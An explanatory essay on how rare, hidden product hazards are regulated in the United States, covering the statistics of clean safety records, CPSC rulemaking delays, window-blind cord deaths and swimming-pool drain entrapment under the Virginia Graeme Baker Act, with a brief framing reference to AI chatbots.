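# How rare, hidden product hazards come to be regulated, and what this means for AI products people use alone

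## Why rare hazards go unnoticed and how American product rules are made

A rare latent hazard is a danger built into a product that seldom causes harm and that an ordinary user cannot see beforehand. Millions of families use window blinds every day, for example, and a few times a year a small child strangles in the cord. Swimming pool drains, portable generators and some infant sleepers have also killed rarely and without visible warning, often while nobody was watching. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for most household goods, is responsible for most such products. Congress created it in 1972. Lawmakers now face a related problem with AI chatbots, which people mostly use alone and which some families blame for suicides, and they began writing rules for chatbots in 2025 and 2026.

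When a hazard is both rare and invisible, users don't know to be careful, and the injuries are spread so thinly that no single doctor or coroner is likely to notice a pattern. Hazards with only one of these properties are easier to guard against or detect. Parachutes seldom fail, but skydivers know that they can, so they pack carefully and carry a reserve. Parents couldn't see the lead in old paint, but it harmed many children, and doctors could find it in blood tests and count the cases.

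### What a clean record proves

If n people have used a product and none has been harmed, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

Suppose each user independently has a probability p of being harmed. The probability that all n users escape harm is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, since any higher value would make a record of no harm less likely than 1 in 20. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

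A trial in which none of 3,000 users is harmed rules out only rates of harm above 1 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 users with no harm, far more than most companies could test before launch. A product that harms 1 user in 100,000 would harm no one in about 97 of every 100 trials of 3,000 people. If it were then sold to ten million people, it would harm about a hundred of them.

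A household's own experience is too small a sample to reveal a rare hazard. According to the CPSC's *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022), cords kill about eight young children a year, and Americans have about 1.1 billion blinds, shades and curtains in use. That is one death a year for every 140 million coverings. This average includes cordless products and homes without children, so the risk from a corded blind beside a toddler's bed is much higher. A family that has had ten blinds for twenty years without an accident has 200 blind-years of evidence. That rules out only a yearly death rate above 1.5% per blind, though the family will still feel sure that blinds are safe.

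### Signature injuries and background rates

The rule of three also assumes that somebody would recognise the harm, which depends on the injury. Thalidomide was a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Thousands of their children were born with very short or missing limbs. Such defects are otherwise so unusual that doctors looked for a cause when they saw a cluster of them, and they had found it by the end of 1961. The defects come close to a signature injury, one so distinctive that a single case points to its cause, yet the discovery still took about four years.

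Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, raised the risk of heart attacks. Many of its users were older people with arthritis, who have a high background rate of heart attacks. The background rate is how often a harm occurs whether or not people use the product. Because it was high, a doctor looking at one patient could not tell whether the drug was responsible. Merck withdrew Vioxx after a trial showed more heart attacks among people taking it than among people taking a placebo.

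Suppose a product has 100,000 users, who would have 1,000 heart attacks a year without it. Chance alone moves that total by about 30 in either direction (the square root of 1,000), so ten extra heart attacks caused by the product would go unnoticed. But ten cases of a limb defect that doctors almost never see would cause alarm.

When a child is strangled by a blind cord, whoever finds the child also finds the cord, but the cord's role can still be missing from the statistics. Most of these deaths are classified as "other accidental hanging and strangulation", with no mention of blinds. CPSC staff therefore estimated the national toll by taking a finding from 2002, that cords accounted for 35% of strangulation deaths among children under five, and applying it to every year from 2009 to 2020. The result, 8.1 deaths a year, is close to the 7.8 a year in the agency's own case files, which is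 some reassurance. The staff regarded both figures as minimums.

### How the CPSC makes a rule

The CPSC has authority over "articles" made for consumers, about 10,000 types of them according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018). Whether a chatbot could count as an article is disputed. Companies generally do not need the agency's approval before they sell a product. The agency acts once the product is on the market, which for a rare hazard tends to mean after people have died.

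Two kinds of standard govern these products. A voluntary standard is a safety specification that an industry or standards body writes, and the CPSC cannot itself enforce it. A mandatory rule has the force of law, and *15 USC 2058* sets out the procedure for making one.

The commission may begin with an advance notice, in which it names the product and the risk, lists the options and asks for comments. It must also invite anyone to submit an existing standard or state a plan to write one. The notice used to be compulsory, but the commission can now go straight to a proposed rule. The proposal must contain the rule's full text and a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. It must also discuss the alternatives and explain why the commission does not expect industry to produce an adequate standard in reasonable time. After an advance notice, the commission has twelve months to publish the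 proposal. It then takes written and oral comments, and within sixty days it must issue the final rule or withdraw the proposal, unless it publishes a good reason for taking longer.

A final rule needs a second cost-benefit analysis and a set of findings. The commission must find that the rule is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk, that it is in the public interest, and that its benefits "bear a reasonable relationship" to its costs. It must also find that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk, so it has to be able to explain why a warning label, for example, would not be enough. Any affected company can then challenge the rule in a federal appeals court, and the court will set the rule aside if the findings lack substantial evidence.

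In 1981 Congress also required the commission to drop its own rule and rely on a voluntary standard if that standard would adequately reduce the risk and companies are likely to comply with it. This is a sensible way to save effort when an industry has solved a problem. But when a hazard is rare, the commission has to judge whether a standard is adequate from a handful of deaths a year, many of them involving products made before the standard.

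The amendments shifted the agency's work from issuing mandatory rules toward helping to write voluntary standards. The Congressional Research Service counted about 40 rules and bans issued under the commission's founding act by 2018, most of them before 1981. In *Held Back*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Gosselar (2008) counted 38 mandatory rules between 1990 and 2007, presumably including those under the agency's other statutes, and 390 voluntary standards that the commission had helped to write. When the commission formally relies on a voluntary standard, companies must report any failure to meet it, but Gosselar found that the commission had taken this step twice in its history. In hundreds of other cases it had deferred informally, which left it with nothing to enforce.

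In 2008, Congress created a faster process for regulating durable infant products such as cribs, without the cost-benefit requirements. The commission used it to make a rule for infant support cushions after finding at least 79 infant deaths in nearly twelve years of data. It proposed the rule in January 2024 and finished it the same year. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, denied a challenge to the rule.

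### Ten years on average

The ordinary route is supposed to take 14 months from advance notice to final rule. Gosselar looked at seven rules that the CPSC had begun by 2004 but had not published in final form by the end of February 2008. On average, the agency had been considering them for 9.6 years, and 5.9 years had passed since the advance notice. The rules for upholstered furniture and baby bath seats had each been pending for 13.2 years, and the rule for crib slats had been pending for 12.9.

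These seven rules are not a fair sample of the agency's work. Gosselar picked rules that were old and unfinished, which guaranteed a long average, and Public Citizen was campaigning for a stronger agency. But because the rules were unfinished, the average also understates how long they would take in full. The individual histories are more informative than the average. Crib slats that came loose had killed 12 children between 1985 and 1996. The standards body, ASTM, refused to tighten its voluntary standard, so the CPSC issued an advance notice in 1996. In 1999, with a mandatory rule in prospect, ASTM changed its mind, and the CPSC stopped its rulemaking. Much the same happened with bed rails, which had killed 14 people between 1990 and 2001.

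Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the agency was just as slow to regulate common hazards. It estimated that furniture fires a rule could address killed 360 people a year. Industry resistance cannot be the whole explanation either. Makers of cigarette lighters asked for a mandatory rule in 2001 because cheap imports did not meet the voluntary standard, and more than six years later they were still waiting.

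The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the delays in *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2014). Its interviewees blamed the required analyses, the cost of litigation and limits on what the CPSC may tell the public about a manufacturer's product. They also blamed a lack of staff. The CPSC had 528 full-time equivalent employees in 2014, down from 890 in 1975. The GAO also noted that the law sets no deadline for finishing a voluntary standard, so a disagreement between manufacturers and consumer groups can delay one for years. According to the GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2012), CPSC staff could attend the meetings on these standards and supply injury data, but the agency's own regulations at the time barred them from voting.

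### Window-blind cords

The GAO's main example was window blinds. A child who gets a cord around the neck makes little or no noise, so a parent in the next room may hear nothing. About two kilograms of pressure can close the jugular vein, and according to research cited by the CPSC, loss of consciousness follows within 15 seconds and death in two to three minutes. Between 2009 and 2021 the CPSC learned of 209 strangulations and near misses among children aged eight and under, 100 of them fatal. Some survivors had permanent brain damage, and at least one was left quadriplegic.

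Warnings did little good. Most of the blinds in the incidents that staff examined still carried the permanent warning label that the voluntary standard required. In a 2016 study for the agency, caregivers did not know how fast a cord could strangle a child or what the safety devices supplied with their blinds were for. People who handle a product every day without trouble, like the family with 200 blind-years in the earlier example, also tend not to read its labels.

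The CPSC began working with the industry in 1994. The Window Covering Manufacturers Association (WCMA) adopted its first voluntary standard in 1996 and kept revising it. Consumer groups wanted cords eliminated wherever a cordless design existed. Some manufacturers objected that this would cost smaller firms too much and price out some buyers. The consumer groups walked out of the talks in 2011 and petitioned for a mandatory rule in 2013, and the commission agreed in October 2014 to begin writing one. Nearly 200 children died between 1994 and that decision, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Challenge of Keeping Hazardous Consumer Products Off the Market*.

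In 2018 the industry removed hazardous cords from stock (ready-made) blinds. The prices of some products doubled, but sales still rose. Custom blinds, which made up about 44% of unit sales, could still have long cords.

It is hard to tell whether the voluntary standards had been saving lives, because so few deaths were reported. The average was 8.8 a year from 2009 to 2014 and 6.7 a year from 2015 to 2021. Chance could easily produce a drop of that size, and the CPSC cautions that reports for the latest years were still coming in. Manufacturers could still interpret the drop as progress.

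In November 2022 the commission voted 4–0 to extend the cord limits for stock blinds to custom ones. A custom blind would have to be cordless or have cords that were either out of reach or no longer than eight inches. Companies had 180 days to comply. The WCMA sued, and in September 2023 the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule.

In *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Judge Pan (2023) wrote for the court that the evidence supported the commission on the main question, its finding that voluntary standards were inadequate. Buyers could leave a tension device unattached to the wall, and a child could pull a retractable cord out far enough to wrap it around the neck. But the court struck down the rule because of how the commission had made it.

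One fault was that the commission had calculated the rule's benefits from its files on the 209 incidents without publishing the underlying reports for comment. The WCMA got about a third of them, heavily redacted, through freedom-of-information requests. Another was that the commission had estimated costs from prices in two large retailers' online catalogues, which listed almost nothing but stock blinds. Custom blinds cost more on average. Pan also found the 180-day deadline arbitrary. At least 401 commenters had called it unworkable and the commission's own staff had recommended one or two years, but the commission had sided with a single manufacturer that thought 180 days was plenty.

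The mistakes over the deadline and the price data were avoidable. The problem with the incident files is more fundamental, because it shows how weak the record of a rare hazard can look when challenged. In 123 of the 209 cases, staff could not establish whether the blind was stock or custom. They could confirm a custom blind in only 36 cases over thirteen years, 15 of them fatal. The WCMA had already objected that the data were anecdotal, that incidents were concentrated in 2009 and 2010, and that nobody knew how old the blinds were. Without endorsing these objections, the court held that the WCMA should have had the chance to test them against the reports.

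Different requirements now apply to stock and custom blinds. A companion rule, which the CPSC (2022) issued on the same day and which was not at issue in the lawsuit, classes hazardous cords on stock blinds as a "substantial product hazard", giving the agency grounds to seek recalls. The industry's own revised standard, ANSI/WCMA A100.1-2022, covers operating cords on custom blinds and took effect on 1 June 2024. It eliminates free-hanging operating cords, according to the Window Covering Safety Council's *Revised ANSI/WCMA Window Covering Safety Standard Goes into Effect* (2024). It still permits retractable cords and, on products other than slatted horizontal blinds, continuous loops with tension devices, according to the council's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Revised Window Covering Safety Standard*. CPSC staff, who by 2022 could vote on such drafts, voted against the draft of this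 standard because of those exceptions.

The manufacturers consider the voluntary standard a success. The WCMA's *U.S. Court of Appeals Vacates Consumer Product Safety Commission Rule* credits it with a significant fall in incidents and says members treat compliance as mandatory. The Consumer Federation of America, which backed the commission in court, points to a two-year-old who died in July 2023, while the case was pending. Both accounts may be accurate. The new standard almost certainly removes most of the danger from new custom blinds, but it came thirty years after the CPSC first raised the issue, and some of the loops are still on sale.

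### The agency in late 2026

The WCMA had also argued that the commission was unconstitutional, because under the 1972 act the president could remove a commissioner only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. The court did not need to decide that in 2023, and later events have settled it in practice. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic commissioners, Mary Boyle, Alexander Hoehn-Saric and Richard Trumka Jr., who had just voted to keep representatives of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, out of the building. A district judge reinstated them. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. In September the Fourth Circuit appeals court upheld the CPSC dismissals, and the district judge closed the case on 30 November, as Bicycle Retailer and Industry News reported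 in *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026).

The commission had meanwhile lost its quorum. It regained one on 8 September 2026, when Brien Lorenze took the oath three weeks after Karen Sessions. In the CPSC's announcement, *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze*, Acting Chairman Peter Feldman spoke of "unprecedented enforcement results" and faster modernisation. A CPSC release of 26 October quoted the agency's inspector general, Christopher Dentel, who praised a better "tone at the top" and credited the leadership with new performance measures and a new centre for spotting unsafe products and illegal shipments. He still listed risk management, resources and information security as challenges. Because Dentel is independent of the agency's leadership, his assessment is useful evidence of how the agency runs itself, but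 it is much weaker evidence of how quickly the agency would notice a new hazard that kills eight people a year.

Critics think that ability has shrunk. In *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026), former staff told Consumer Reports they fear the agency is weaker than ever after more than a year of cuts. Its rulemaking has also changed direction. In August 2025 the CPSC withdrew pending rules on table saws, recreational off-highway vehicles and aerosol dusters, according to *CPSC Declares a Regulatory "Turning Point"* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Within a day Feldman announced new standards for infant neck floats and water beads.

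## Swimming pool drains

Pool drains kill far fewer Americans than window-blind cords do. The CPSC knew of 11 deaths between 1999 and 2008, about one a year, compared with about eight a year from cords. Yet Congress passed a law on drains in 2007, while the cords on custom blinds still come under a voluntary standard. The size of the risk can't explain the difference. Some drain injuries are gruesome and hard to forget, and one of the children who died was the granddaughter of a former secretary of state.

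### How a drain holds a swimmer

A pool pump draws water through drains in the floor and skimmers at the surface, pushes it through a filter and returns it to the pool. While a drain is open, the pressure in the pipe behind it is only a little lower than the pressure in the pool. If a swimmer covers the opening completely and the pump has no other source of water, the pump keeps pulling and the pressure in the pipe drops. The water and air above then press the swimmer onto the drain with a force equal to the pressure difference multiplied by the area covered.

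A round drain 8 inches across has an area of π × 4², or about 50 square inches. If the pressure in the pipe falls 7 pounds per square inch (psi) below the pressure in the pool, the force is 7 × 50 = 350 pounds, about the weight of two grown men and more than a rescuer could lift. *In the Name of Safety*, an article in the trade publication Pool & Spa News, gives 350 pounds for a standard pump. Some sources give 700 pounds, which is best read as an upper limit because it would take a near-total vacuum. Atmospheric pressure at sea level is 14.7 psi, and 14 × 50 = 700.

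CPSC staff sort these accidents into five kinds. In body entrapment, suction holds a large part of the body, such as the back or abdomen. In limb entrapment, an arm or leg goes into an open pipe. In mechanical entrapment, a finger, a toe, clothing or jewellery catches in the cover. Hair entrapment needs little suction. The current sweeps long, fine hair through the holes in a cover, where it knots, and the swimmer cannot raise her head. Evisceration, or disembowelment, happens when a small child, usually between two and six, sits on the open drain of a wading pool and the suction pulls the intestines out through the rectum. According to the CPSC's *Guidelines for Entrapment Hazards*, a small change in pressure is enough to cause this injury, and it happens almost instantly.

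Disembowelment is a signature injury, since hardly anything else in ordinary life could cause it. Other kinds of drain entrapment can end in drowning, which often happens for other reasons. By 1996 the CPSC had reports of more than 700 deaths in spas and hot tubs since 1980. If a drowned child came free of the drain before anyone arrived, the death could easily look like a drowning that had nothing to do with the drain.

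A pool manager was also unlikely ever to see an entrapment. The CPSC received 26 reports from public places between 1999 and 2008, when there were about 300,000 public pools in the country. That is roughly one report per 115,000 pool-years. Someone who ran the same pool for thirty years had about a 1 in 3,800 chance of seeing a reported case. Even if nine in ten cases went unreported, the chance of seeing any case would be only about 1 in 380.

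### Ways to make a drain safe

The simplest protection is a cover that a swimmer's body can't seal, such as a domed "anti-vortex" cover, which leaves gaps for water to flow around the body. A second drain on the same pump also works, because the pump draws through the open drain when a swimmer covers the other one. In preliminary tests by the National Swimming Pool Foundation, a blocked drain in such a system had no vacuum. In a gravity system, pool water runs into a separate tank and the pump draws from the tank, so swimmers are never exposed to the pump's suction. All of these are built-in safeguards, which protect people without requiring them to notice or do anything.

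A safety vacuum release system (SVRS) is a backup for a drain that a body can still block. It detects the rise in vacuum and lets air into the pipe or stops the pump. In March 1996, CPSC staff assessed a pump cut-off of this type presented to them by David Stingl, whose company later sold such devices. It reacted within a second, which the staff concluded was fast enough to prevent drowning by suction. They could not say that it would prevent every disembowelment, because nobody knew the minimum suction and duration that would cause one. The device would not free a swimmer whose hair was knotted in the drain cover.

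The CPSC guidelines described two drains as the better solution but acknowledged that owners would be more likely to buy a device than to dig up the pool floor. They were less favourable to an emergency switch beside the pool, because somebody else has to be there to press it. Even if someone does, a valve that stops water from flowing backwards can preserve the vacuum after the pump stops.

### The warnings before 2002

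A child in California died in a drain accident in 1974, and a boy in Henderson died in 1981. Both cases came up in a lawsuit over injuries to Valerie Lakey, a five-year-old. On 24 June 1993, she was in a club wading pool in Cary, North Carolina, when she sat on a drain opening. Somebody had removed the cover, and four adults could not pull her off. She lost about 80% of her intestines, and four years later she still needed intravenous feeding for about 12 hours a day, according to WRAL's *Family Reaches Settlement that Guarantees $25 Million Payment*.

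The family's lawyers, including the future senator John Edwards, argued that the pool-equipment maker Sta-Rite had failed to act despite knowing of at least a dozen earlier cases in which drains had trapped or injured people. Sta-Rite blamed the club for not fastening the cover. The jury awarded $25 million in compensatory damages, the largest award in the state's history. Sta-Rite agreed not to appeal, and the family gave up its claim to punitive damages. Earlier settlements with the club ($500,000), the county that had certified the pool ($2.5 million) and the maker of the pump ($2.9 million) brought the total to $30.9 million.

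Sta-Rite's defence had some merit, since a fastened cover would have protected Valerie. But a company that sells drain covers across the country can expect a few to come loose every year, even if no single club expects it. Of the 11 deaths that the CPSC recorded between 1999 and 2008, six involved a missing or broken cover. The company would also have learned far more from a dozen cases than the club could from its own clean record.

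The industry had written standards well before Valerie's injury. From about 1982, voluntary standards for spas and hot tubs required makers to have their drain covers certified for a maximum flow of water. A 1987 standard, A112.19.8, set tests for how strong the covers were and how easily they trapped hair. But these standards covered new equipment, and most of the danger was in older pools.

On 3 June 1996 the CPSC (1996) issued a public alert. The week before, a 16-year-old girl in New Jersey had drowned when her body sealed a spa drain. The agency knew of 18 cases since 1980 in which drains had trapped part of a child's body, five of them fatal, and 49 cases since 1978 in which fittings had caught people's hair, 13 of them fatal. It advised owners to have two drains for each pump, check the drain covers and know where to find the pump's switch.

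The guidelines followed in 1998, after a meeting that the agency's chairman had called in July 1996. They list seven confirmed deaths from body or limb entrapment since January 1990, whereas the alert's total since 1980 was six, even with the New Jersey girl added. Either staff had found more cases since the alert, or its age limit of 14 had left some out. The guidelines also list 15 disembowelments between 1980 and 1996, none of them fatal as far as the CPSC knew. But WRAL reported that the boy in Henderson had died in the same way as the child in California, whose accident was similar to Valerie's. The agency may never have learned of his death, or staff may have filed it under another heading.

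The CPSC said the guidelines were not mandatory, though many states and towns referred to them in their building codes. The agency then worked through voluntary standards, as it usually did. In 2000 it asked the standards body ASTM to write a specification for vacuum-release devices, and in 2003 it proposed that model building codes require vacuum relief. By May 2006 it had reports of 130 people trapped since 1990, 27 of whom had died (CPSC, 2006), but it still had no mandatory rule.

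### Graeme Baker and Abigail Taylor

On 15 June 2002 Virginia Graeme Baker, aged seven, went with her mother and four sisters to a graduation party in McLean, Virginia. One of her sisters ran to tell their mother, Nancy Baker, that Graeme was in the hot tub. Baker found her at the bottom and pulled again and again, "not understanding what was holding her down", as she told Pool & Spa News. Two men eventually freed Graeme, using enough force to break the flat 8-inch drain grate. She died soon afterwards.

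Adults reached Graeme while she was still in the water but could not save her, because none of them knew about the suction or how to release it. The CPSC had described this type of accident in its alert six years earlier. Its guidelines had identified a flat grate as a hazard if a body could cover it and cause suction to build up.

Nancy Baker became a campaigner, and her father-in-law, the former secretary of state James Baker III, gave the family access that few families in its position have had. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Democratic congresswoman from Florida, sponsored H.R. 5850, which died in a House subcommittee in 2006. The Senate passed its own version, S. 3718, but the bill did not get the two-thirds majority it needed in the House.

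In June 2007, six-year-old Abigail Taylor sat on the drain of a wading pool at a Minnesota golf club and lost much of her small intestine. She died the following March, after transplant surgery. In a footnote to its statistics, the CPSC explains that staff moved one 2007 injury to the 2008 deaths because the victim had died after prolonged medical problems, a description that fits her case.

By then Congress had passed the Virginia Graeme Baker Pool and Spa Safety Act. Supporters had attached it to a large energy bill, which Wasserman Schultz described as "a vehicle to pass it", and President Bush signed the bill on 19 December 2007. Congress set the requirements itself, so the CPSC did not have to justify them with the findings it would have needed for its own rule.

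### What the Act requires

The Act requires every pool or spa drain cover made or sold in the United States to meet the A112.19.8 standard or a successor, and the CPSC adopted a newer version in 2019. The Act also required public pools and spas, including existing ones, to have compliant covers by 19 December 2008. "Public" includes pools and spas at hotels, clubs and apartment complexes as well as municipal ones.

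A public pool needs a second layer of protection if it has a single drain that a body could block. It also needs one if it has several drains less than three feet apart on the same surface, presumably because one person could cover two at once. *Suction Entrapment Pool Drain Cover Recall Impacts Nearly a Million Pools*, by the law firm Brais Law, lists the owner's options: installing a vacuum-release system, a vent that limits suction, a gravity system or an automatic pump shut-off, or disabling the drain. The CPSC can also approve equivalent systems.

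The Act did not require owners of existing home pools and spas to upgrade them. According to the Texas health department's page *Virginia Graeme Baker Pool and Spa Safety Act Information*, the cover standard applies to all drain covers on sale, but only public pools must install safety equipment. A family with an old flat grate could therefore keep it until it broke. Seven of the 11 people who died between 1999 and 2008 were in residential pools or spas. One of them was Graeme Baker, and the Act did not require anyone to change the spa where she died.

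### Who wrote it

A vacuum-release device cost about $500 to $1,000, and few people outside the pool industry had heard of one before the Act put it on the list of permitted backups. Some in the industry suspected that the manufacturers had written their own product into the law. Jennifer Hatfield of the Florida Swimming Pool Association told Pool & Spa News she understood that the child-safety charity Safe Kids and the Pool Safety Consortium had drafted the bill before her association saw it. Paul Pennington, the owner of the device maker Vac-Alert, had founded the Consortium, a group of equipment makers.

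Alan Korn of Safe Kids said that the Baker family had helped write the bill, and that Vac-Alert, Stingl Products (another device maker), some drain manufacturers, a few Florida pool-service companies and the industry's main trade association had also been brought in. Wasserman Schultz remembered only committee staff, the CPSC and Safe Kids being involved, and insisted, "We didn't have a legislative writing party." Pennington declined to be interviewed, and Stingl did not return the magazine's calls.

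These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If Safe Kids consulted the device makers and then worked with the congresswoman's office, the makers could have influenced the text without her negotiating with them. The makers stood to profit. But the CPSC had judged vacuum-release devices a reasonable backup in the 1990s and had been asking for a standard for them since 2000, so the devices would probably have been on the list anyway. The Act also let owners choose something else.

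A better objection to vacuum-release systems is that they can fail. In 2012 a three-year-old girl became trapped on the single drain of a wading pool after its cover, held by two screws instead of four, came off. The CPSC recorded in its count for 2009 to 2013 that the pool's vacuum-release system did not activate. The owner stopped the pump with another switch, which freed her at once. She had a prolapsed rectum and left the hospital the next day.

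### One year to comply

The Act gave public pools a year to comply. The YMCA and the National Recreation and Park Association asked the CPSC for more time, as did Thomas Lachocki, who ran the National Swimming Pool Foundation. Manufacturers were still getting covers certified as the deadline approached and could not supply 300,000 pools. Some pools also needed the hole beneath the cover rebuilt. State laws often required health departments to approve such work, and the departments had too few staff to approve it by December. Lachocki warned that an owner might have to choose between breaking state law, breaking federal law and closing the pool. The Act had also provided $5 million a year for public education, but no programme yet existed.

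The CPSC granted no delay. Pool operators in three Florida localities had ordered drain covers in the autumn of 2008 and were still waiting for them on 20 December. El Paso's parks department closed at least three pools and took 20 calls a day from residents asking when the pools would reopen. On 29 July 2009, when Seattle reached 103°F for the first time on record, 11 of the city's 25 wading pools were shut. Rick Earnhardt, a licensed contractor in Pennsylvania who had refitted about 50 pools that year, said that unqualified people were making some pools more dangerous and that he had seen covers welded to the pool floor.

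Lachocki's deeper worry was that closures would cause drownings, because fewer children would learn to swim. This is plausible. Drowning killed 761 children aged 14 and under in 2004, so a rise of even 0.2% would cancel out saving one child a year from a drain. But a rise that small would be too small to detect in the statistics, and no one has shown that it happened.

### A million wrongly rated covers

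Each drain cover has a flow rating in gallons per minute, the highest flow at which it has passed its tests. The installer has to match the rating to the pump. If the pump draws more water than the rating allows, the cover may trap hair or hold a body even when it is intact and firmly screwed down, and nobody can tell by looking at the drain that the flow is too high.

In May 2011 the CPSC and eight manufacturers recalled about a million drain covers because their ratings were wrong. Hartman and Eslocker (2011) of ABC News wrote in *Drowning Risk Prompts Biggest Ever Recall Of Backyard Pool Drain Covers* that their network had reported nine months earlier that laboratories might have tested millions of covers improperly. Most of the recalled models had gone on sale in December 2008, the month of the deadline, according to the CPSC's *Eight Manufacturers Recall Pool and In Ground Spa Drain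 Covers*. Some pool owners had therefore closed their pools, waited months for a part and then learned that it might not be safe.

Many pools did not have to replace their recalled drain covers. The CPSC's chairman, Inez Tenenbaum, said that pools with several main drains or gravity drainage could keep theirs, but that operators of wading pools and in-ground spas should act immediately (Consumer Reports, 2011). The manufacturers paid for parts and labour. The recall notice listed no injuries. This is reassuring, but with only about one death a year nationally, two and a half years without a known injury from these particular covers is weak evidence that they were safe.

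### What happened to the numbers

The CPSC's staff counts cover pools, spas and whirlpool baths. The figures below come from the counts for 1999 to 2008 and 2009 to 2013, and from *2014–2018 Reported Circulation/Suction Entrapment Incidents Associated with Pools, Spas, and Whirlpool Bathtubs* (Zhang, 2019), an analysis by an agency statistician. Staff could not determine the location of ten cases in the first period and two in the second.

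| Period | All reported cases | In public places | In homes | Deaths in public places | Deaths in homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2008 (ten years) | 83 | 26 | 47 | 4 | 7 |
| 2009–2013 (five years) | 33 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2014–2018 (five years) | 11 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

In December 2017 the CPSC (2017) celebrated "a full decade" without a child's death from drain entrapment in a public pool or spa. The period was actually nine years, since the requirements took effect in December 2008, but the record was still good. Nancy Baker said lives had been saved and families "spared unimaginable grief".

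Chance probably does not explain the whole improvement. At the earlier rate of 1.1 deaths a year, the expected number of deaths between 2009 and 2013 was 5.5, and the probability of seeing none was about 1 in 250. The evidence is weaker for public pools alone. They had averaged 0.4 deaths a year, and at that rate the probability of no deaths was about 1 in 7 over five years and about 1 in 55 over ten.

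Even if the fall in deaths was real, the Act may not have caused it, because deaths were already falling before the Act. The guidelines counted seven deaths from body or limb entrapment and ten from hair entrapment between 1990 and 1996, about 2.6 a year. The rate for 1999 to 2008 was less than half that, although the later count was, if anything, broader because it included whirlpool baths. State building codes and better covers on new spas probably helped, and publicity from the Lakey verdict may have too. If the trend had continued without a federal law, deaths would have become very rare anyway.

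Homes offer a rough comparison, because the Act did not require their owners to refit anything. Deaths there fell from seven in the decade to 2008 to two in the decade after, while deaths in public places fell from four to none. These numbers are too small to show that public pools improved more. The comparison is also imperfect because homeowners who bought a new cover after 2008 got a compliant one, and the publicity around the Act reached them too.

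The non-fatal cases are harder still to interpret. Reports from public places rose from 2.6 a year in the ten years to 2008 to 4.2 a year in the five years after the deadline. This is probably because people who had heard of the Act were more willing to report minor accidents, such as a navel ring caught in a grate, since new covers and backup devices are unlikely to have made public pools more dangerous. The reports are voluntary, and the CPSC says it cannot be sure that it has received reports of all the deaths, let alone the injuries. Some of the drop to 11 cases in 2014–2018 may therefore reflect less reporting as interest faded.

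The Act probably prevented some deaths. It put new, firmly attached covers on pools where people had been dying because covers were missing or broken, and it added a backup where a single drain remained. But it is hard to credit the flow ratings with the good record of the first years, because so many of the ratings were wrong. The statistics cannot separate the Act's effect from other causes of the improvement.

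### Deaths after the Act

Both deaths between 2014 and 2018 happened in home spas with uncovered drains. In May 2014 a four-year-old boy drowned when his left hand got caught in the only drain. His great-grandparents were close by but could not free him. The cover had come off about two years earlier and nobody had put it back, according to *2013-2017 Reported Circulation/Suction Entrapment Incidents Associated with Pools, Spas, and Whirlpool Bathtubs* (Zhang, 2018). Over those two years the household may well have come to believe the open drain was harmless, much as a family with old blinds comes to trust the cords. In November 2016 a seven-year-old boy drowned when an uncovered floor drain caught his hand and foot.

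In March 2018, a 12-year-old boy and a friend were playing in a public pool, the indoor lazy river of a hotel, where pumps keep water moving through a channel. After diving to a large grate 22 times, the boy lifted it off. He then started diving into the hole beneath it, and on the seventh of these dives a six-inch suction pipe caught his leg. At a pressure difference of 7 psi, a pipe that wide pulls with about 200 pounds of force. He was under water for almost eight minutes but survived, and he left the hospital days later.

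Six years later, eight-year-old Aliyah Jaico died in another hotel's lazy river. She disappeared while swimming with her family at a DoubleTree hotel in Houston on 23 March 2024, and searchers found her hours later inside a large pipe. Her mother's lawsuit alleges that the pool "violently sucked" Aliyah into a gap in the system, according to Claims Journal's *Mother of 8-Year-Old ‘Violently Sucked’ into Houston Hotel Pool Files Wrongful Death* (2024). KPRC 2's *Lazy river pools don’t have specific inspection requirements in Houston* (2024) gave the causes of death as drowning and mechanical asphyxia. The city inspected commercial pools once a year.

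Aquatics International's *Child Killed in Suction Entrapment at Houston Hotel* reports that inspectors who visited after the death listed about 20 infractions. Part of one suction cover was missing, though it may have broken during the search. The pool had been open to guests, but the hotel could not produce documents showing that its covers complied with the Baker Act. Compliant covers were the one thing the Act required of every public pool, and the deadline had passed 15 years earlier.

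Aliyah's death may not break the record that the CPSC celebrated in 2017. Zhang's analyses report only that no child died from being trapped "on a suction outlet cover" in a public pool or spa, and Aliyah was inside a pipe. The agency was also slow to update its figures. In May 2024, two months after Aliyah died, its annual drowning report, *Pool or Spa Submersion* (Yang, 2024), still referred readers to the count that ended in 2018.

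New covers can be unsafe too. In July 2025 the CPSC (2025) told people to stop using Tooetoy covers, sold on Amazon, because they lacked the required markings and failed other requirements. Small recalls of covers from other Amazon sellers followed. The CPSC's *TopHomer Pool Drain Covers Recalled Due to Risk of Serious Injury* (2025) applied to about 1,040 covers, and the CPSC's *Yeeluzan Pool Drain Covers Recalled Due to Risk of Serious Injury* (2026) to about 640. In June 2026 the CPSC announced two more recalls, of about 570 covers in total. The agency also sent a notice of violation to the Chinese seller of another brand, Asixxsix, but the seller did not agree to a recall or offer a remedy, so the CPSC could only warn the public.

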